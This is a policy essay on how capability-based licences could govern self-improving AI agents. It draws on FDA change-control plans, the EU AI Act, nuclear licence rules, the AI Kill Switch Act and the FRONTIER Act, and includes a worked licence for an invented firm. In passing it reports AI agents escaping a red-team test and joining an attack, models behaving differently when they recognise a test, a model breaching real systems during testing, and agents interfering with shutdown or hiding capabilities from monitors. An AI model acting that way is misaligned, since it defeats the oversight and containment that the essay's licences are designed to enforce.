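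FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, a method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, and plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test images and the score that the retrained version must reach. The company could release that version without asking the FDA again if it reached the score, and would otherwise have to keep the old version in use.

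In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing its software include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal product, which the FDA can seize. Plans can also cover changes that the software makes automatically, the National Law Review notes, so they could in principle suit a system that updates its own weights.

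The law also limits gradual decline. The FDA clears many devices by comparing them with an older one, and the comparison must use the older device as it was cleared, before any changes under its plan. An AI licence would need a similar rule. If each weekly version could score 1% lower on a safety test than the one before, then after a year the system could score 41% lower than the version the regulator tested, even though every update had passed.

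The FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main approval routes, according to Healthcare Dive. A regulator can evidently run this kind of scheme, but we can't tell from the number of authorisations whether the updated products are safer.

The comparison with AI agents fails mainly because medical software has a defined intended use, and Healthcare Dive reports that any change must stay within it. The X-ray program has one use, and doctors can establish the right answer for each test image. An agent that writes and runs code has many uses, and training that makes it better at fixing software may also make it better at breaking into it. Advanced agents might also recognise a test and behave differently, which X-ray software is very unlikely to do.

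The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. A provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The Act defines high-risk systems mostly by their use, such as sorting job applications. Its rules for these systems are law but don't apply yet.

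The Act also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's output affects what it learns next. For example, a recruitment system that learns from how well new employees perform would get no data on good applicants it had ranked too low for an interview, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. An agent that trains on its own successful runs has the same problem if it cheated in some of them.

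For most high-risk uses, though, the provider does the assessment itself, and no official approves the list of future changes. A provider could therefore describe those changes so broadly that almost any change would qualify. This arrangement may be tolerable for a system with one narrow use, but it would be a weak control on a general agent that rewrites its own harness.

### What a reactor licence does when something goes wrong

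Reactor licences also set out what the operator must do after crossing a limit. An American reactor licence includes "technical specifications", which are limits and testing duties based on the plant's safety analysis. According to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, for example, that figure becomes the limit.

The most serious limits, called safety limits, protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, automatic devices must act before the reactor reaches one. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit anyway, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC and investigate the cause. The operator can't restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it.

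The operator has more freedom with lesser problems. The specifications also set the minimum equipment that must be working. If a backup pump fails, the operator must either shut down or follow a permitted remedy, such as repairing the pump within a set time. An operator that follows the remedy can keep running the plant without new permission. Other specifications require regular tests of the equipment. NRC's *Renewed Operating License No. DPR-40*, for a plant in Nebraska, refers to a federal rule that lets operators make some changes without asking permission, provided the changes meet set criteria.

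An AI licence could copy this structure closely. Software would warn the operator after the agent had run for 11 hours and stop it at 12. If the agent still ran for 13 hours, it would then stay off until the regulator allowed a restart. If only the log server failed, the operator would pause the agent, repair the server and resume.

The numerical limits would be much harder to justify than the structure. Engineers can set a pipe's pressure limit by calculating when it would burst, but nobody can calculate when an agent would become dangerous. A 12-hour limit would therefore be a judgement about how much unreviewed work is acceptable. A safety analysis of an AI system could also be out of date within a week, whereas a reactor's design changes slowly.

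Shutting a system down can also cause harm. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and an agent that stops halfway through the joinery's payroll leaves half the staff unpaid. A licence should require a safe way to stop, including a person or backup system that can finish urgent work.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require companies to be able to stop certain AI systems. It would not create a licence. The bill covers systems whose training and other development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

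The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a risky account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving essential work to an earlier version.

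An emergency order could be issued only after the Secretary had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds don't require anyone to be harmed, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding a capability from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the last of these could include an agent that deleted ledger entries to make the accounts balance.

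After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

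The Hugging Face incident, which happened a few days before the bill was introduced, probably would not have qualified, because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good argument that the exclusion still applied.

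The revenue test could also exclude new models. If each model counts as a separate technology, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the duty could not begin until 2028. The Secretary could correct this, because the bill provides for yearly updates to the main definitions.

Shutdown is practical when the developer runs the model on its own computers, as Anthropic's shutdown of Mythos and Fable showed. It is much less practical once people have downloaded the weights. Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that an abrupt shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight. The bill's milder measures partly address this risk, but only if the companies that depend on a model have a backup.

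### Limiting who can use a capability

A licence could also require the developer to control who uses the system. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could use or download models with deliberately limited capabilities, intended for learning. Researchers and businesses could use stronger models, with registration, identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems. A developer could not publish the weights of frontier systems, and would have to keep records of use and be able to withdraw access.

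A system's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. Each of these four axes gives a number from 1 to 3, and the system gets the highest:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Under this rule, a chat model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be in the top tier, which it wouldn't be under a trigger based only on planning, tools, memory and self-improvement. A developer also couldn't lower a system's tier by leaving out one capability while another remained high.

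But the joinery's agent would probably end up in the top tier too. Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0 to 4, and a level 3 system works for extended periods with authority over external actions. That level pushes a system towards the top tier, and any system offered for autonomous operation belongs there whatever its other scores. A firm with six employees would then need vetting to use a bookkeeping agent. Averaging the four scores would let the joinery avoid vetting, but it could also put a dangerous chat model in a lower tier. It would be better to measure autonomy by what the agent can affect, for example by how much money it can spend.

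Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, to certify the tiers. They accept that restricting frontier models would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that some weights would leak anyway. The proposal is new, and they report no trial of it.

### When a company drops its own rule

A company can adopt most of these duties without a law, but can also drop them. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. Anthropic removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

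Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft of the policy, told TIME that he worried about the loss of fixed thresholds because danger might increase gradually, with no single moment at which anyone raised the alarm.

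A pause by one company could achieve very little if its competitors caught up within months. But the pledge was mainly useful when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. A promise with an exception for competition therefore gives the public little assurance when several companies are closely matched.

A licence condition would have required Anthropic to ask the regulator for a change and obey the old rule while it waited. Its licensed competitors would have had to follow the same rule, which would have removed much of the reason for dropping it, though foreign developers might still have been exempt. California's SB 53 is weaker than such a condition because it requires large developers to follow their frameworks but lets them change those frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

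Legal duties can be short-lived too, as the Commerce Department's June letters to Anthropic showed. A licence is more durable than a promise only if the regulator must give reasons for relaxing it and can resist pressure to relax it.

### A specimen licence

Suppose an invented company, Harrow Research, runs an agent that finds new suppliers for manufacturers. Harrow downloaded a model's published weights and retrains them every week on the agent's recent work. The agent can run for 12 hours at a time, use code and web tools, and keep notes for 90 days. Its licence might have these conditions:

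1. The agent stops after 12 hours. No copy of it may continue the job until a named employee has read the log and approved the next run.
2. An employee approves every email to an outsider and every payment over £100 before it goes out.
3. The agent has two tools. One runs code on a computer with no network connection, and the other reads web pages but cannot submit forms. Harrow may not connect another tool without the regulator's approval.
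4. Harrow logs every action in a place that the agent cannot alter.
5. Harrow deletes each note after 90 days, keeps passwords out of the notes and lets inspectors read them.
6. Harrow may change the weights once every seven days. Each version starts from the weights that the regulator licensed and learns only from the last 90 days of work.
7. Each version must pass the licensed tests before it runs, and Harrow must send the regulator the results.
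8. If the agent runs for more than 12 hours, makes a payment without a required approval or interferes with its own shutdown, Harrow turns it off and waits for the regulator's permission to restart.

Harrow must train each new version from the licensed weights because of the memory limit. If each version built on the last, something from a note that Harrow deleted in March could remain in the weights in December. Starting afresh also prevents small declines from adding up. But it means Harrow has to train on about 13 weeks of data each time, rather than one week.

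In June, Harrow connects a payment tool so that the agent can buy samples. Harrow also starts updating the weights every day, without asking the regulator about either change.

| Condition | Effect of the payment tool | Effect of daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| 12-hour runs | No breach | No breach |
| Approval of emails and payments | Breach at the first unapproved payment over £100 | No breach |
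| Permitted tools | Breach as soon as Harrow connects the tool | No breach |
| Action log | Breach if the log misses any payments | No breach |
| 90-day notes | Breach if the agent saves the bank password in its notes | No breach |
| Weekly updates from the licensed weights | No breach | Breach at the second update within seven days |
| Tests before running | No breach of the wording | Breach if a version runs before its tests finish |
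| Shutdown until the regulator agrees | Applies after a payment without a required approval | Does not apply |

Harrow has therefore certainly broken two conditions, even if the agent never buys anything and every new version is excellent. The tool breach is like the failed pump at a reactor, because Harrow can disconnect the tool and keep running the agent. An unapproved payment of £500 would be more serious, and Harrow would have to keep the agent off until the regulator allowed a restart.

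Whether Harrow has also broken the testing condition depends on its schedule. If the tests required by the licence take 30 hours, a version that finishes training on Monday night can't lawfully run on Tuesday morning. But if Harrow tests several versions at once and runs each one only after its tests finish, it breaks only the weekly limit.

The licence in this example also has two mistakes. The agent could make 20 payments of £99, or £1,980 in total, without anyone's approval, so the regulator should have limited total spending as well. The tests it required were also designed for a system that couldn't pay anyone. A new version could pass them all and still spend recklessly, so the regulator should add payment tests before it approves the tool.

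Harrow could apply to make the daily updates lawful. But if the tests wrongly fail 5% of good versions, weekly updates would produce two or three false alarms a year and daily updates about 18, and someone would have to investigate each one. Harrow may not need daily updates, since the existing licence already lets the agent save new notes every day, which an inspector can read.

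## How could the conditions be checked and enforced?

To enforce a capability condition, a regulator has to learn that a system exists, test it, decide whether it has crossed the capability threshold, watch for later changes and act on a breach. Private companies hold most of the information the regulator needs.

| Step | What the regulator needs to know | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that a system exists | Who is training or running a large model, and where | Data centre owners, cloud providers, the developer |
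| Testing it | How the model performs in its best harness | The developer, until it gives testers access |
| Deciding whether it has crossed the line | How far the results might understate its abilities | The developer and any outside testers |
| Watching for change | Changes to weights, harness, tools and memory | The developer, its customers, or anyone who downloaded the weights |
| Acting on a breach | Where copies are running, and who depends on them | The developer, cloud providers and customers |

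### Finding the systems

Training compute is a convenient first filter, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and the data centre's owner knows who is using them. Registration can then connect the chips to a responsible company. The FRONTIER Act, the pending bill that would license outside verifiers, would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the statement must list the company's offices, main owners and contacts, but not its models. The bill would also require large developers to send a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, which would give the government more information than the disclosure statement.

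Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that AI companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

A reporting deadline can't fix this. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but the 72 hours start only when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the agents' last recorded messages.

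Staff may know about a problem before their company admits it. The European Commission has launched a confidential whistleblower tool for technology workers and can interview a company's employees during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

### Why a test shows only a minimum

A test gives a lower bound on a system's capability. Completing a task shows that the system can do it, but a system that fails might still be capable of it with more time, clearer instructions or better software.

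One reason is weak elicitation, which means the testers didn't get the model to perform as well as it can. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers led by the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the limit on each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Testers who used the lower limit would have underestimated the same models, and a criminal could reach the higher limit just by paying for more tokens.

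New software can also raise a model's performance after the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the harness managed its context, without changing the weights. In a 2023 survey, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements they studied, such as better prompting and tools, raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A licence test could therefore be out of date within months even if nobody retrains the model.

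Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently while it lasts.

A regulator can reduce the first two problems by setting a minimum budget for each test, using the developer's best harness and repeating the test when better software appears. It can also start the duty below the level it considers dangerous. If a score of 80 would be dangerous and a year of better software usually adds 15 points, the duty could begin at 65. The regulator would have to add this margin to the one for ordinary measurement error, which is at least a factor of two for time horizons.

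Stronger tests can also be more dangerous. In September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had got into three companies' real systems during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model used information it found online and guessed passwords. A regulator that ran such tests itself would need better isolation than Google had.

A government would also need access to the model. American export-control orders delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos by months, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an EU official admitted this could happen again. A government can't count on testing a foreign model promptly if the developer's own government can stop the developer from sharing it.

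### Who has to prove what

When test results are uncertain, it matters a lot who has the burden of proof. A developer that had to prove its system couldn't plan a week's work might never succeed, because a system's failure in tests doesn't prove that it can't do the task. If the regulator had to prove that the system could, the developer would have a reason to test less thoroughly and keep few records.

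The burden should depend on what the duty costs. Let p be the chance that a system is above the line. Let H be the harm that the duty would prevent if the system is above it, after subtracting the duty's cost, and let C be the cost wasted if it isn't. The duty is worth imposing when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H).

Suppose an extra round of testing would waste $5 million on a system below the line but prevent $95 million of harm from one above it. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance that the system is above the line exceeds 5%. A suspension that would waste $400 million or prevent $600 million of harm is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 40%.

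This suggests making the developer prove that it doesn't need cheap safeguards such as testing and logging, and making the government justify an expensive suspension. A law could also presume that a duty applies once a system reaches a specified score on a specified test. The developer could rebut this with specified evidence, such as results from a second laboratory. The EU AI Act already has a rebuttable presumption based on training compute, but regulators would have to agree on a test before they could base one on a capability.

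### Rules that arrive before the measurements

No such agreement exists for self-improvement and loss of control, a criticism Khan (2026) makes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June review for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. The review examines OpenAI's blueprint of the same name, which proposes a federal framework for frontier AI. OpenAI wanted Congress to turn the common elements of state AI laws into federal law and override the states. Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models before release and measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

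Khan objects that there are no agreed ways to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and that the blueprint would have CAISI develop them later with the companies it was measuring. A duty to monitor something that nobody can yet define can't bind anyone. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, though several of its duties depend on the term. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead with one if CAISI missed its deadline.

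The criticism is strongest for rules that depend on a threshold and weaker for a duty to disclose figures a company already keeps, such as those the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would cover.

Khan's other main point is that the order in which Congress enacts the rules matters. Congress can override state law with a single clause, but building test methods and a supply of qualified assessors takes years. If the override comes first, the state rules will disappear before the federal ones work.

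The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month after Khan's review, could create this gap. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's override clause as aimed at state laws such as California's SB 53. The House text does not delay that clause, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. California could therefore lose the power to enforce parts of its law a year before the replacement applied, though a court might decide that the ban on "new substantive obligations" does not apply to existing laws.

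A revision might narrow the gap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, so it would need the definition that Khan found missing. The bill's other main author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

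### Licensed verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would do much of the continuing supervision. Each very large developer would have to retain one. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including those the company used only internally. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the government at the same time.

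A system that changes itself may change a lot in the six months between reports. Harrow Research, the invented company whose licence allows weekly updates, would produce about 26 versions in that time. The bill partly deals with this by requiring a supplemental report within seven days after a verifier concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But the seven days start only when the verifier reaches that conclusion, so the developer should also have to report each change.

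#### Independence

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary for AI Security would write rules on conflicts of interest, funding disclosure and checks on the verifier's staff and leaders.

But the developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. The bill forbids developers from making their annual auditor's pay depend on the result, but it leaves any similar rule for verifiers to the Under Secretary. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a verifier that angered one of them could lose a fifth of its possible clients. The government could avoid this by assigning verifiers to developers and collecting the fees itself. Khan suggests that with so few laboratories, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent.

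#### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence after finding any of the following:

- the plan it submitted is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a change has compromised its independence;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its legal duties;
- a model it verified has not reached acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

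In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice. Revocation would be an important sanction because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

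The bill would give a developer 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about a problem its verifier raised, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. Failing to reply would bring a penalty, but the House text sets no clear penalty for declining to fix the problem.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly says of outside testing in general that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The regulator could make the recommended fix a condition of the licence.

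### Suspending a model

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could act without warning if there was no time. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both took all the time allowed, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired.

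At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the Secretary would also decide whether the evidence was adequate, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until the order became final. A developer could therefore lose six weeks of business before a judge considered the evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on current facts.

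The power may be broader than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The House text defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, the power could cover a model that might help with a major cyberattack, even if nobody was planning one. A court might require more, since "imminent" ordinarily implies urgency.

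Orders of this kind still differ from a suspended licence, because the developer can restart the model if the Secretary does nothing for 90 days. If Harrow's agent makes a large payment without approval, its licence is suspended and the agent stays off until Harrow persuades the regulator to allow a restart.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has had similar powers since 2 August 2026, and it can use them even when no catastrophe is imminent. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office can require a developer to provide information and can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce that risk. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit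 Modell-Rückruf* that a spokesman, asked in September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, said even a recall was possible in extreme cases.

So far, the Commission has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright.

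On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which of them had happened in Europe, according to ECO. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission about their July incidents before they became public. Virkkunen said these reports still didn't give her an overall picture. No fine, restriction or recall appears to have followed by early December.

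The Commission's investigations normally begin with questions, so four months is too short to conclude that it won't use its stronger powers. But it may not have enough staff. The New Indian Express reports that the AI Office has around 125, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says is nowhere near enough. The FRONTIER Act would need fewer government experts because verifiers would do much of the technical work, but its suspension power applies only when the danger is extreme.

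### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is hard to regulate under a law that applies to products on the market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that the AI Act does not cover research, testing or development. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the Act does not apply during testing but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face incident.

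Even if the Commission is right, its powers would begin only after the escape it wanted to prevent. They might never apply to a model that stayed inside the company and helped build a more capable successor. A licence that covered training and internal use would avoid both problems, because the developer would need permission before giving the model access to its research systems.

The FRONTIER Act's verification and suspension rules already cover internal use. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants to add language on containing models.

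An inspector would still depend heavily on the developer's records, but data centres' records could provide a partial check. If a developer reported that an internal model used 5% of its computing and the data centre's records suggested 40%, the inspector would know to ask the developer to explain the difference. This works less well when the developer owns the data centre, as some of the largest developers do.

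### Open-weight models that strangers modify

Harrow Research downloaded its model, so the original developer may not know that Harrow exists. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can remove the safeguards, add tools or train the model further, and the developer can't retrieve their copies through a recall.

An open-source licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the EU's safety duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. But those duties mainly fall on the original developer. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be more than 10^25 FLOP. Harrow's weekly updates would use a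 tiny fraction of that, even if one of them made the agent much better at breaking into computers.

A suspension under the FRONTIER Act would extend to fine-tuned or compressed versions of the suspended model and to later models trained substantially on its output. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted in concert with them. It would probably not bind someone who had downloaded the weights months earlier and worked alone.

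The regulator can therefore act most effectively before the weights are published. It could require the developer to remove the model's safeguards, add the most powerful tools that other people are likely to give it, train it further at low cost, and test the result. If the modified model exceeded the limit, the licence could forbid publication of the weights but allow customers to use the model through the developer's own servers. After publication, the regulator could require cloud providers to act against large-scale misuse, but that wouldn't stop someone running a small model on a privately owned computer.

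### Developers in other countries

A country can enforce its rules against a foreign developer if the developer wants something there, usually customers, chips or investment. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's requests in August. If they refused to cooperate, the EU could fine them or keep their models off its market, but it couldn't inspect a laboratory in China without Chinese consent.

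The United States can also limit access to chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau and colleagues. Such a rule can slow a developer down, but American officials can't use it to find out what the developer's models can do. Controls on market access and chips would not stop a well-equipped developer that served only its own country.

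#### MIRI's proposed agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction, has proposed a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the institute's Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes that members ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban would start at about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4.

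Because the members wouldn't trust one another, they would track AI chips and move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Inspectors would check where the chips were and what they were being used for. At about 10^15 operations per second each, 16 H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A developer hiding one small cluster would therefore struggle to break the ban, though it could reach the monitored range in about a week.

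Better training methods would weaken these limits, because developers could get the same capability from less compute. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, such as a method for training one model across thousands of small, scattered clusters. Governments would enforce this with legal bans, interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protection.

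The research limits would be much harder to verify than the chip limits. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs buildings and a lot of electricity, but a few people can develop a new algorithm privately and test it on a small computer. The research limits could also stop useful work, since a more efficient training method might help a hospital as well as someone trying to build superintelligence.

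Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They accept that the political will does not exist and that progress in AI methods could make the agreement less effective. The agreement largely avoids having to measure planning or self-improvement, but only by prohibiting the large training runs and research that might produce them. A licensing regime that allowed some of that work would still need capability tests, and each country would have to trust the others' results.

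### What American agencies could do now

No existing federal statute gives an agency general power to license AI models, but several could support parts of a licensing regime.

Export law is probably the strongest legal basis for enforcing the conditions. As the June letters to Anthropic showed, the Commerce Department can require a licence before foreign people get access to a model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most of these decisions from the usual rules on agency procedure and court review. But export law doesn't give the department a general power over Americans using a model in the United States, and it generally doesn't cover software that its owner has published for anyone to download.

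In 2023 President Biden used another statute, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A later president could try to restore the reporting duty if Congress kept the relevant powers in force, but such a duty is much weaker than a licence.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its safety practices, but it can't make every developer seek approval before release. Sector regulators can go further within their own fields, as the FDA does with medical software, but a developer doesn't need FDA approval to release a general coding agent.

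The FRONTIER Act would remove some of this flexibility. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June and based it on such a risk, the developer could ask a court to declare the letter unenforceable.

### Legal challenges to a licence

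An agency that based a licensing regime on these older statutes would probably lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Requiring approval for frontier models would very likely count as such a decision.

A new statute would solve that problem, but its wording could still be disputed. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so if Congress wrote "general planning" without defining it, judges might choose the meaning. Congress could reduce this risk by stating what harms the tests and thresholds should prevent and expressly giving the agency power to set them.

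The Constitution generally requires a warrant for a surprise inspection of a business, with an exception for a few closely regulated industries such as mining and firearms. The Supreme Court read that exception narrowly in 2015. Inspectors of AI companies might therefore need a warrant, or have to give the licence holder a chance to object first, unless it had validly agreed to inspections.

Revocation also takes time. The *Administrative Procedure Act* normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it suspends or revokes a licence. The agency can skip these steps if the violation is wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. Harrow would probably get a chance to disconnect its payment tool, unless its agent were emptying other companies' bank accounts.

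Free speech may be the hardest issue for open-weight models. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that a licensing rule for exporting encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights count as speech. In a 1965 film licensing case, the Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and get a prompt court decision.

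If courts applied that rule to weights, the government might have to prove that a model was too dangerous to publish, rather than the developer having to prove that it was safe. The government would have to rely on tests that show only a lower bound on what the model can do. A limit on what Harrow's agent can do with a bank account would be much easier to defend, because it regulates payments rather than publication.

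## Would compute, company size or use be a better trigger?

Compute, company size and use are all easier to establish than capability, but each can miss a system that could do serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends choosing a trigger that fits the purpose of the law. It also considers how hard each trigger is to measure, when a developer can know the result and whether outsiders can check it.

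| Trigger | When the developer knows | Can an outsider check? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Partly, from data-centre records | Small models with good software or a lot of computing at run time |
| Company size | When it sets its budget | Yes, from the accounts | Small firms that build on open models |
| Use | When someone puts the system to work | Yes, if the use is public | Internal models, and agents with no fixed use |
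| Capability | After training, and again after each new harness | Yes, with access to the system | Systems that nobody has tested |

### Compute

A developer has to budget for a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use months before it knows what the model can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that waiting for evidence of capability is untenable, because by then the model may already have caused harm or been stolen. With a compute threshold, a regulator could ask for a risk assessment before training starts, and might eventually require approval.

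In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute the best available first filter. It tends to rise with capability, costs little to calculate and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Cloud providers can also check it. By their figures, an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations would therefore take 20,000 of them about six months at full speed, and the owner of the data centre would notice use on that scale.

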